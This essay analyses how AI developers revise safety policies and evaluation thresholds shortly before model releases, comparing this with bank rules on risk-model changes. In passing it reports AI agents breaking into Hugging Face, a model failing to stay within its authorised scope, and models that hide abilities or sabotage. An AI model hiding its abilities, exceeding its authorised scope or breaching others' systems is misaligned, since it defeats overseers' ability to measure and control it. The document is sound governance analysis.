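|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic requires tests every six months instead of every three | Looser | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 days later | Three months led to rushed testing |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI stops rating persuasion and adds other areas to study | Mixed | o3 and o4-mini, 1 day later | Focus on the risks that matter most |
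| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic's security standard no longer covers theft by certain employees | Looser | Claude Opus 4, 8 days later | Logged as a "minor revision" |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy and drops a pledge to pause | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Claude Mythos Preview (limited access), 42 days later | Lessons from two years of use |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic defines what counts as doubling the rate of AI progress | Settles an ambiguity on the side that is harder to reach | Claude Mythos Preview, 5 days later | Readers found the wording unclear |
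| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic revises its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear from the log | Claude Opus 4.8, 2 days later | The new threshold fits the danger better |

The October 2024 change came out of Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy. The company had finished its latest tests three days late, and said the delay had allowed better elicitation. It then doubled the interval between tests, which looks bad so soon after breaking the rule. But in the same review, Anthropic disclosed a flaw that outsiders would have struggled to find. Some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts, which makes measured risk too low. Anthropic judged the effect was probably small and said it had started tracking such gaps.

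### OpenAI stops rating persuasion

In its first framework, OpenAI graded its models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion, although recent models had already reached medium in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It also stopped distinguishing between low and medium, so outsiders could no longer see when a model moved from one to the other.

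Removing persuasion may not have affected the launch of o3 the next day. Under the old framework, OpenAI could release a model rated medium once safeguards were in place, so persuasion would have blocked o3's release only if OpenAI had rated the model high in that area. But OpenAI rated o3 only in the three areas it still tracked, so outsiders can't check how o3 would have scored on persuasion under the old rules.

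OpenAI explained the change by saying that it already prohibits people from using its products for political manipulation and builds in safeguards to enforce this. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. Zvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even on OpenAI's list of areas for further research. He had valued its inclusion because other developers' frameworks left it out.

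Other parts of the revision went the opposite way, such as new categories for models that could replicate themselves or hide their abilities. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new attention to models that act against the company's wishes while staff use them internally, but raises concerns about the cybersecurity thresholds. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, but complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a particular use.

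The revision also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment. The usual argument for such a clause is that OpenAI's system adds less danger if people can already get the same ability elsewhere. That may be true, but the rival's release has raised the total danger, so a rating based on added danger could fall while the world becomes less safe.

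### A narrower security standard for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 includes a security standard for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that Level 3 had to stop. A new footnote then excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) counts employees as sophisticated if they can get access to systems that process the weights.

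The size of this change depends on how many employees have that access, and Anthropic didn't give a number. Few companies can fully protect a secret from the people who work with it, so the old standard may have been impractical. But Anthropic relaxed it eight days before first having to meet it for a released model. Under the old wording, the company might have had to delay Opus 4 or admit that it fell short.

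Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced Opus 4 as the first model released under Level 3. Anthropic applied the level as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it. So within about a week, the company made Level 3 easier to satisfy and put a model under it sooner than its rules strictly required. Looking at only one of these decisions would give a misleading picture of whether the company was becoming stricter or more lenient.

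### Sixteen employees and one question

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic's policy required a written case explaining how the company had reduced the danger of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

The automated tests could no longer settle whether the model had the ability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model scored 0.612 on a set of research tasks where only a score below 0.6 would have ruled it out. In another test, the model made a program run 427 times faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff and on general impressions of the model.

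The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven respondents thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said yes. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help, or reporting that it barely improved their productivity.

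Those inconsistencies were a good reason to contact the respondents again. But Anthropic reported them for only "several" of the five people it contacted, so at least some of the follow-up seems to have been prompted only by the answer. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which draws on nonpublic details of the survey, calls the follow-up selective. An even-handed rule would have been to contact everyone whose answers conflicted. Some respondents wrote that the model had enough "raw power" for the job and sometimes finished week-long tasks in under a day with a little help. If any of them answered no, Anthropic had reason to contact them too.

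Anthropic reported that each of the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Its system card gave the result as 0 out of 16. METR later found that one of the five had never directly answered the question in the follow-up, and that Anthropic had decided this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. In fact, fifteen people had said no and one hadn't directly answered, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report.

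If each of the eleven who said no had only a one in ten chance of changing their mind in a similar conversation, the chance of at least one new yes would have been 69%. One or two new yes answers wouldn't have altered the decision, because Anthropic expected a model over the threshold to get many across most areas of its research. But it had set no number in advance, so it could decide afterwards what "many" meant.

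JPMorgan's VaR model and the bank's $6.3 billion risk estimate went to different people, so it is hard to compare how they were treated. In this case, the same company asked employees one question about one model and followed up only on the unwelcome answers, which is asymmetric scrutiny whatever the motive. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think anyone had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

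The design of the survey may have mattered more. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all eleven people who answered no could have thought the chance was 40%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%. The introduction described the survey as a main input on whether the model crossed the threshold, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought both could encourage staff to give answers that made the model look less capable.

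Anthropic had also changed whom it surveyed. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of its models, while this one included staff from general research and infrastructure. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people who have hardly used a model can't judge it well. The new group reported smaller productivity gains than earlier groups had. Anthropic could have shown how much of the difference came from the change of sample by reporting the heavy users' answers separately.

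METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic itself called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also prepared a sabotage risk report as if the model had crossed the threshold, so far less depended on the survey.

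### A virology threshold that readers could check

Anthropic changed another threshold in the same system card. In one of its trials, experts with doctorates use a model's help to write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders then count the critical failures in the instructions, of which there can be up to 18. Fewer failures mean a more dangerous model. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, arguing that this better reflects the obstacles people face when following written instructions in a laboratory.

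The new threshold makes the warning harder to trigger, but it didn't affect the result. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both thresholds. Anthropic printed the old threshold beside the new one, so readers can check this.

The two models' users also had different amounts of time. The group using the previous model, Opus 4.5, had four days, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. The Opus 4.5 group averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, which makes the newer model look less dangerous, but Anthropic pointed out that such differences might explain some of the results. With a fourth day, the Opus 4.6 group might have had fewer failures, and the choice of threshold would then have mattered more.

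### A higher bar for automated research

Anthropic replaced its safety policy less than three weeks after applying it in the Opus 4.6 system card. Under the old policy, Anthropic had publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under version 3.0, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors and introduces regular risk reports and published safety goals. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, fix what hadn't and make its decisions more transparent.

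Dropping the pledge changed the consequences of a bad rating for the company, without changing any model's rating. This could lead staff to rate models more honestly, because they have less reason to hope a model stays below a threshold if crossing it no longer means stopping work. JPMorgan's reviewers might have taken longer over the new VaR model if being over the limit hadn't meant selling positions. But a more accurate warning is less useful if nobody has to act on it.

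Anthropic also set a much higher threshold for automated research. In February the first question was whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, and Anthropic thought it highly probable that some model would soon meet that threshold. By April a model had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic kept part of the old requirement under another heading. It decided that its concerns about misaligned models with wide access applied to Mythos Preview, and published a separate risk assessment.

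Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, published five days before the Mythos Preview system card, clarified that the doubling meant faster overall progress in AI capabilities, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic said this left the substance of the policy largely unchanged, and the original wording, about compressing two years of AI progress into one, supports that. But the choice of reading mattered, because the median respondent in the Opus 4.6 survey put the productivity gain at 100%. Taken literally, staff estimates for the previous model had already met the looser reading, a doubling of productivity.

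Anthropic's argument for the stricter reading is reasonable. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so the company expects doubling the pace of progress to take much more than doubling each person's output. METR's experience also suggests that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, which is another reason not to base a threshold on their estimates.

Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend would predict. Anthropic attributed the extra gain to causes other than AI doing research. Its procedure was to first measure whether overall progress had sped up. If it hadn't, the company could be "reasonably sure" that AI wasn't speeding it up, and if it had, staff would investigate why. This saves effort, but only a worrying result leads to a search for other explanations. The procedure can also miss a real speedup from AI. If progress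 would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI doubled it, the overall pace would look unchanged.

Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three more months of work on its tools. This time the company published the answers without first holding a "clarifying dialogue", which it suspected would have lowered the numbers, as one had in February. Publishing the unrevised answers is an improvement, although the company's prediction assumes that only the yes answers needed clarifying.

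Anthropic called the results consistent with the model falling short of an entry-level researcher. Zvi replied that Anthropic should have asked whether the results ruled out the model reaching that level, and he thought they didn't. The final decision rested mainly on the judgement of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on talking with employees and watching them use the model. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement.

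Anthropic also found an error that had made measured risk too low, the kind of error that asymmetric scrutiny tends to leave uncorrected. Its tests had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of text (roughly, word fragments), even though those models could handle a million. Anthropic reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and published the new scores, which didn't change its earlier conclusion.

### Higher ratings and held-back releases

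OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra suggests that developers don't always push measured risk down before a launch. In August 2026 the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model was Critical, its first to get that rating. It began a limited release two days later. OpenAI could have avoided confirming the rating before the launch by continuing to call the evidence preliminary.

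OpenAI had little room to give a lower rating, however, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and people would not have believed it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra came near the Critical threshold. New monitoring would add about 20% to the company's computing needs. The Critical rating brought extra safeguards and restricted access but didn't stop the release, so it was easier to admit than it might have been.

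OpenAI shelved the planned October launch of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters relayed in September 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also covers this decision and a pause in training. Shelving the launch is better evidence than the Astra rating that OpenAI is willing to accept a bad result, because it gave up a planned product.

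On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, an unwelcome conclusion for a company about to sell shares to the public. It had warned in its prospectus that this might soon happen. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had judged from "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before the announcement, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The two conclusions can both be right, since the system card covers a single model and the announcement concerned the direction of the company's research.

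A prospectus gives a company different incentives from a system card. Investors can sue if the company leaves out a danger, while an unnecessary warning does it relatively little harm. So the November decision may partly reflect who would read the prospectus. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that it hadn't always immediately recognised a significant acceleration in model development. If Mythos Preview was one of those cases, the company's reassuring explanation in April was wrong.

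Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

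Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, though he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. Fourteen days is better than none, but Anthropic is still compromising for the sake of its schedule by adopting less than a quarter of the wait it considers safe.

These cases show that developers sometimes accept unwelcome results. They are weaker evidence of how developers treat borderline results, such as Opus 4.6's score of 0.612 against a threshold of 0.6, because Astra's rating followed a public attack and Anthropic made its determination as METR was finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled.

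### Are the dates suspicious?

Anthropic issued seven numbered revisions of its policy between October 2024 and May 2026, and at least four took effect within eight days before a major release. If revisions fell on random dates, the chance of four or more landing that close would be about 2% with a release every 45 days, or about 9% with one every 30 days. These figures slightly overstate the pattern because the eight-day cut-off was chosen after looking at the dates.

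Rule changes probably do cluster shortly before releases, and there are ordinary reasons for this. Staff who apply a written threshold to a new model are the people most likely to notice that its wording is unclear, and a company needs to settle its rules before it publishes a decision under them. But staff also know roughly how the new model performs when they decide what the rule should mean, which makes a biased revision more likely.

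Two of the four revisions, the change to the testing interval and the narrower security standard, loosened requirements. Version 3.1 settled an ambiguity in favour of the reading that is harder to reach. Version 3.3 moved the weapons threshold two days before the release of Opus 4.8, but the direction is unclear from the log entry. The release probably didn't depend on that change, because Anthropic (2026) found that Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview.

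### Who checked the changes?

Anthropic's log lists no reviewer for any of these revisions. The company describes its decisions about individual models more fully. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams wrote a report, a separate internal team criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided. METR received an internal review of the February risk report, but that review is not public. Outsiders can see that Anthropic has people whose job is to object, but not what they objected to or whether they looked as hard for reasons to raise measured risk as for reasons to lower it.

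Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust hadn't done so for the August 2026 report.

Outside review also takes longer than the gap between models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi complains that outside testers get only days before a release, while new models arrive every month or two. METR began its official review of the February risk report on 6 March and published the review on 8 May. By then Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

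## How do existing rules treat a change that lowers measured risk?

When a change lowers a bank's measured risk, a regulator can take note of it, require prior approval, or limit how much the bank gains from it. Some rules treat changes that raise measured risk the same way, while others are deliberately stricter about changes that lower it. After JPMorgan's losses, American senators proposed one rule of each kind.

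### Two proposals from the Senate

In March 2013, the Senate subcommittee's fifth recommendation was that regulators should require banks to disclose any model that materially lowers a portfolio's measured risk or capital requirement, and should then investigate that model. The rule would be deliberately one-sided, so a bank whose new model doubled its VaR would not have to disclose it.

Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, made the other proposal in *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2012), a letter to bank regulators. (Its printed date, 23 May 2012, must be a slip for 2013, because the letter discusses the subcommittee's March 2013 hearing.) Under the Federal Reserve's manual, examiners were to ask further questions when a bank's model used unconventional techniques. Levin instead wanted regulators to bar a nonstandard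 technique until the bank had shown that its results were at least as accurate and reliable as those of the earlier model. JPMorgan's new VaR model had contained such a technique, a set of calculation tools called West End, which neither the bank's reviewers nor its regulators had tested.

The two proposals would apply to different changes. Suppose a bank cuts its VaR by 40% through a standard choice, such as using 250 days of past prices instead of 500. The bank would have to disclose the change under the subcommittee's rule but wouldn't have to prove anything under Levin's. If a bank adopted an untried technique that raised VaR by 40%, Levin's rule would require proof, but the subcommittee's wouldn't require disclosure.

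Levin's test is also hard to apply because a model can be inaccurate in either direction. Over 250 days, losses should exceed a 95% VaR 12 or 13 times. If the old model has no such exceptions and the new one has 25, both miss the expected number by about the same amount. A regulator who looked only at the size of the error could call the two models equally accurate, although the old one overstated risk and the new one understates it. The subcommittee's rule avoids this problem because regulators would only have to check whether the figure fell. But it doesn't specify how large a fall has to be to trigger an investigation or what the investigators should look for.

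### What American regulators did

American regulators don't appear to have turned either proposal into a general rule. They adopted a market risk rule in August 2012, before the Senate's report. It requires a bank to notify its regulator promptly if it materially changes its modelling assumptions, or changes an approved model in a way that materially alters a trading portfolio's RWA. The duty applies whether RWA rises or falls, and the rule sets no percentage for what counts as material. A bank needs approval before it first uses a model to calculate capital, but only has to give notice of a later change.

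What a bank uses a model for can matter as much as whether a change lowers measured risk. According to Levin's letter, JPMorgan didn't submit its January 2012 model for approval because it planned to use it for internal limits and public reports, not for calculating capital. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) later decided that the bank should have sought approval. A strict rule about capital models could therefore have failed to cover the change that brought the CIO back under its limit. Levin also asked regulators to consider requiring banks to use the same VaR models for limits, public reports and capital, which would have closed this gap.

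In an examination after the losses, the OCC found that JPMorgan was using 40 VaR models that its own validation group had rejected. The CIO had used another model for several years without internal approval, because the developers never gave the reviewers the documents they asked for. The OCC made the bank recalculate and raise its RWA. Rules about which changes need review make little difference if a bank can keep using models its reviewers have rejected.

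In September 2012, JPMorgan introduced another VaR model, which lowered VaR by about 20% for the CIO, the investment bank and the bank as a whole. Regulators raised no objection at the time. The subcommittee hadn't studied the reasons for this change, and it may have been a good one. The fifth recommendation would have required someone outside the bank to find out whether it was.

American guidance on model risk has since become less demanding. In the older text, the FDIC told banks to validate material changes, whether they raised or lowered the result, and to justify any claim that a model was conservative, since an assumption that raises the figure in one model may not do so in another. That advice would have applied to JPMorgan's new VaR model, which its author had called conservative.

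The Federal Reserve's 2026 text has no separate instruction to validate material changes, although it lists the scope of a change among the factors that should affect the timing and depth of validation. It also allows for cases where a bank may use a model before validation is complete because of an "urgent business need". The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected and consider extra controls. A desk about to breach its risk limit could easily describe a new VaR model as urgent.

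Simple spreadsheet arithmetic no longer counts as a model under the new guidance, although the FDIC had warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it used statistical methods, but its best-known error was a mistaken division in a spreadsheet. Supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for not following the guidance, but regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

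### Europe's one-sided rule for loans

The European Union has a rule much closer to the subcommittee's. The rule, introduced by the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), covers the models that banks use to calculate RWA for loans. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts technical rules for banks, published its proposal for this regulation in December 2013, nine months after the Senate's report. The EBA's account of the regulation's history doesn't mention that report.

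A bank usually has several rating systems, each covering one type of loan, such as mortgages. It needs its supervisor's approval for a change to a rating system that lowers the whole group's credit RWA by at least 1.5%, or the RWA of the loans under that system by at least 15%. For a smaller reduction of at least 5% of the system's RWA, the bank must give two months' notice, during which the supervisor can object, according to Better Regulation's *Article 5 Changes to the IRB approach not considered material*. An increase in RWA, however large, does not trigger either requirement by its size alone.

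The EBA's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026) proposes amending the 2014 regulation, which was still in force in July 2026. The amendment needs the European Commission's endorsement. It keeps all three percentages and clarifies how to calculate them. A bank has to run the old and new methods in parallel on the same loans for a single date.

The amendment does add one trigger that the text calls an increase. A bank that extends a rating system to additional loans needs approval if their RWA is at least 15% of the RWA the system already covered. This trigger measures how far the bank is extending the model beyond the loans it was built for, so it isn't really a rule about rising risk figures.

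Some types of change need approval even if they leave RWA unchanged. Under the amendment, these include replacing a simple linear model with a more complex one, such as a neural network, and switching from the bank's own default records to external data. The EBA reasonably argues against relying on the percentages alone, because a fundamental change to how a model ranks borrowers may affect RWA only at a different stage of the business cycle, and a calculation on today's loans can miss it. For example, a new model could give the same RWA as the old one in good times but a much lower one in a recession.

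The EBA also estimated that about 70% fewer changes would need approval if size were the only trigger. So most of the changes that supervisors had to approve in the years it examined hadn't lowered RWA enough to reach the percentage thresholds. Those years included a large programme of repairs to banks' models, so the share may be different in future.

### Lenient and strict tests

The EBA's amendment also covers changes to the tests that a bank uses to validate its models, so it is unusually relevant to AI evaluation. The 2014 regulation requires approval for changes to the validation framework. Under the amendment, a bank would have to give the supervisor two months' notice before removing a test of a model's performance or lowering the standard for passing one, if the change clearly made validation more lenient. If it added a test or raised the standard, it could notify the supervisor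 afterwards.

The EBA wants banks to improve their validation quickly without the risk that they miss flaws in their models. A bank can start using a stricter test at once, but it has to wait before using a more lenient one. The rule depends on whether the test becomes stricter or more lenient, not on whether risk-weighted assets (RWA) rise or fall. A stricter test might reveal that a model overstates risk and so lead to lower RWA.

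The word "unequivocally" in the EBA's text limits this rule. A bank that removed a test without replacing it would have to give notice. If it replaced the test with one that was better at some things and worse at others, it could argue that the effect was unclear. METR's revisions of its time-horizon tasks were mostly mixed in this way, and many changes to AI evaluations probably would be too.

### Falls that the percentages miss

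Suppose a bank has credit RWA of €100 billion, of which €40 billion comes from its system for company loans. It introduces a method that lowers RWA by €2 billion and simultaneously corrects an old mistake, which raises RWA by €0.6 billion. The EBA wants banks to assess modifications made together as one change. The net fall is €1.4 billion, which is 1.4% of the bank's credit RWA and 3.5% of the RWA from the company-loan system, so the bank doesn't have to seek approval or give advance notice on grounds of size. If it had made only the first modification, it would have needed approval.

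The EBA introduced this grouping to stop banks from splitting a large fall into several small ones. It also requires the bank to show how much each part of a bundle contributes, so a supervisor who reads the documents can find the €2 billion. But if the bank only has to report the change afterwards, the supervisor may not read the documents until the new method has been in use for months.

When a single change affects several rating systems, the bank assesses each system separately. Suppose a bank has four systems with RWA of €25 billion each, and a change cuts each by €1 billion. Each system's RWA falls by 4%, and each fall is 1% of the group's total. The change doesn't reach any of the percentage thresholds, although the bank's RWA has dropped by €4 billion. The EBA considered adding up the effects but preferred separate assessments, partly to reduce the burden on banks.

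Small changes can also add up over time, which a rule applied to one change at a time isn't designed to detect. If a bank made a different change each year, and each lowered its RWA by 1.4%, its RWA would be 6.8% lower after five years without any single change reaching the 1.5% trigger. The ban on splitting wouldn't apply, because these would be separate changes.

In all three examples, the type of change might still trigger approval or notice. The amendment lists many types of change that require two months' notice whatever their effect, including changes to the rating criteria and the removal of years of data. If a change's category is unclear, the bank must choose the stricter one.

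The bank must also explain why it is making the change, including whether the change corrects a flaw that the bank's own reviewers or the supervisor found. Someone independent inside the bank has to check its choice of category. These duties also cover changes that raise RWA. Over several years, a supervisor could use the files to see whether a bank's corrections mostly raised or mostly lowered RWA, although the files would contain only the changes that the bank adopted.

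### Why the EBA wants fewer approvals

The amendment would reduce the number of changes that need approval, because the EBA found the system had become overloaded. Supervisors were spending so much time on banks' applications that they had less time to investigate problems they had noticed themselves. Banks were waiting a long time to use improved models, including some that corrected known deficiencies. If a bank's current model understates risk, slow approval can keep the wrong figure in use for longer.

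The EBA considered lowering the percentage thresholds so that more falls in RWA would need approval, but it expected this to catch mostly changes that didn't deserve a closer look. That is some evidence against treating every fall as suspicious. However, it rests on the EBA's judgement about which changes supervisors would want to pursue, not on a count of how many changes turned out to be wrong.

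### Trading models count both ways

A separate European regulation, 2015/942, covers models for trading risk such as VaR. It amended the 2014 regulation (Better Regulation, *Article 1 Amendments to Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014*), but its numerical triggers apply to both rises and falls.

A bank does a parallel run to find out whether a change needs approval. If the change moves the relevant risk figure by at least 1% on the first day, the run continues for up to 15 trading days. The bank needs approval if the change moves any one risk figure by 10% or more on any of those days, or their total by 5% or more. The bank can stop the run as soon as the change reaches either level. As with loans, some types of change need approval whatever the numbers are.

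The different treatment of loans and trading makes some sense. A bank's loans change slowly, so if a new model lowers their RWA today, it will probably still do so next month. Traders can reverse a position overnight, and a model that gives a lower VaR for today's positions may give a higher one for tomorrow's. Comparing the models on a single day therefore doesn't reliably show whether the new one generally lowers measured risk. A 15-day comparison is more reliable, but it can still miss how the models differ in a market crash or on positions the desk hasn't taken yet.

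This regulation would have been stricter than the American rule on a change like JPMorgan's, but only if the bank used the model to calculate capital. It would also have required approval for a model that doubled VaR, and the bank would have had to keep using the lower figure for capital while it waited.

### A limit on the reward

The Basel Committee's output floor instead limits how far a bank's own models can lower its total RWA. Once the floor is fully in force, that total can't be lower than 72.5% of the figure given by regulators' standard formulas. The EU is phasing in the floor, from 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2026 to 72.5% in 2030.

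Suppose a bank's own models give RWA of €100 billion and the standard formulas give €140 billion. The full floor is €101.5 billion, so the bank must use that figure. If a model change lowers the bank's own figure to €98 billion, it must still use €101.5 billion. If the standard formulas gave €130 billion instead, the floor would be €94.25 billion and the bank would benefit from the whole €2 billion reduction.

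The floor reduces a bank's incentive to look for errors that overstate risk, and no one has to judge whether a particular change is right. It can also mean that a correction that raises measured risk adds less to RWA. For the bank at €101.5 billion, raising its own figure from €100 billion to €102 billion adds only €0.5 billion to the RWA it has to use. But a bank well above the floor has the same incentives as before, and the floor has no effect on a model used only for internal limits.

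The EBA cites the floor as one reason supervisors can require approval for fewer changes. But not every bank that changes a model will be near the floor, especially before 2030. A 55% floor would limit the bank in this example only once its own figure fell to €77 billion.

### A change of 2% in each direction

A bank with RWA of €100 billion is considering two model changes. One would lower its RWA by 2%, or €2 billion, and the other would raise it by the same amount. At a capital requirement of 10%, the first would free €200 million of capital and the second would require another €200 million, unless the output floor applies.

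For the trading rules, assume that the bank's trading models account for €10 billion of the total. The change is a fifth of those models' RWA and moves their daily risk figures by about the same proportion. For the rule on loans, assume that the change affects one rating system and isn't of a type that needs approval or advance notice anyway.

| Rule or proposal | RWA falls by 2% | RWA rises by 2% |
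|---|---|---|
| Senate subcommittee's recommendation | Disclosure and investigation, if 2% is material | Nothing |
| Levin's proposal | Proof of accuracy, if the technique is nonstandard | The same |
| EU rule for loans | Approval first | Notice afterwards |
| EU rule for trading models | Approval first | Approval first |
| US market risk rule | Prompt notice | Prompt notice |
| US guidance of 2026 | Validation suited to the change, at the bank's discretion | The same |
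| Full output floor, with a standard figure of €140bn | No gain | RWA for capital rises by €0.5bn |

Only the subcommittee's recommendation and the EU rule for loans treat a change more strictly because it lowers measured risk. The EU rule uses percentages that a bank can calculate, whereas regulators would have had to decide what the subcommittee meant by "materially". But the subcommittee's recommendation would have covered any risk model, including one that a bank used only for its own limits.

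### California: changed policies and changed tests

AI developers have no equivalent of RWA, so a legislator can't simply require approval for a change that lowers it by 1.5%. The laws that apply to them mostly concern the safety framework. The developer whose system scored 58% on practice break-ins, against a threshold of 50%, could release it by raising the threshold to 65%, which changes its policy, or by removing tasks until the score falls to 45%, which changes its test.

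California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Raising the threshold to 65% would almost certainly count as a material change, and so would lowering it to 40%, because the duty applies in both directions. Nobody has to approve either change, and a developer that raised the threshold the day before a launch could wait until four weeks after the launch to publish its justification.

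A developer that removes the tasks may have to publish and justify the change if its framework names them or sets rules for choosing them. If the framework contains only a general promise to test for dangerous hacking ability, it needs no amendment. Developers that describe their tests in detail therefore have more changes to justify in public than those with vague frameworks.

SB 53 does require a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Here the report would give the 45% score, but the law doesn't specifically require the developer to add that the same system scored 58% on the earlier version of the test. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A prosecutor might argue that leaving out the 58% was misleading, and the developer would reply that the removed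 tasks were faulty. The outcome would probably depend on whether the tasks were faulty, so someone would need to examine them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California's approach to frameworks, so the same distinction between a changed policy and a changed test should matter there.

### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) covers testing in more detail. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. When a signatory updates its framework, it has to record what it changed and why, and give the new version to the European Commission's AI Office. It would have to record raising the threshold to 65%, just as it would have to record lowering it. The AI Office can question the change, but the signatory doesn't need its approval first.

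The code also requires the developer to report on each model, describing the evaluations and explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office would see how the developer reached 45% and could ask about earlier versions of the test. As in California, the developer has no specific duty to report the old score alongside the new one.

For elicitation, the code requires evaluators to use methods that minimise the risk of underestimating what a system can do, including the risk that the system deliberately performs badly. A developer that lowered the score by taking away good hacking tools could therefore break the code, even if it never changed its framework. The code does not impose a matching duty to guard against tools that make a system look more dangerous than it is.

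The rule on updating a model report is also one-sided. A signatory has to update the report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. If it published a score of 45% and a better test later gave 58%, it would probably have to revise the report. It would have no such duty if it published 58% with strong safeguards and a later test gave 45%. This makes a lower score less urgent to report, but the rule doesn't address a developer that revises its test until it gets a score it likes and only then writes the report.

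Under the EBA's amendment, a European bank would have to tell its supervisor two months before removing a validation test. Neither the code nor SB 53 has a comparable waiting period for a developer that makes its safety evaluation more lenient.

### Audits and the White House accord

Other measures concern who checks the developer. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers. AB 1405, another Californian bill from that year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would set standards for their conduct. Neither Californian bill makes a fall in measured risk a reason for closer scrutiny.

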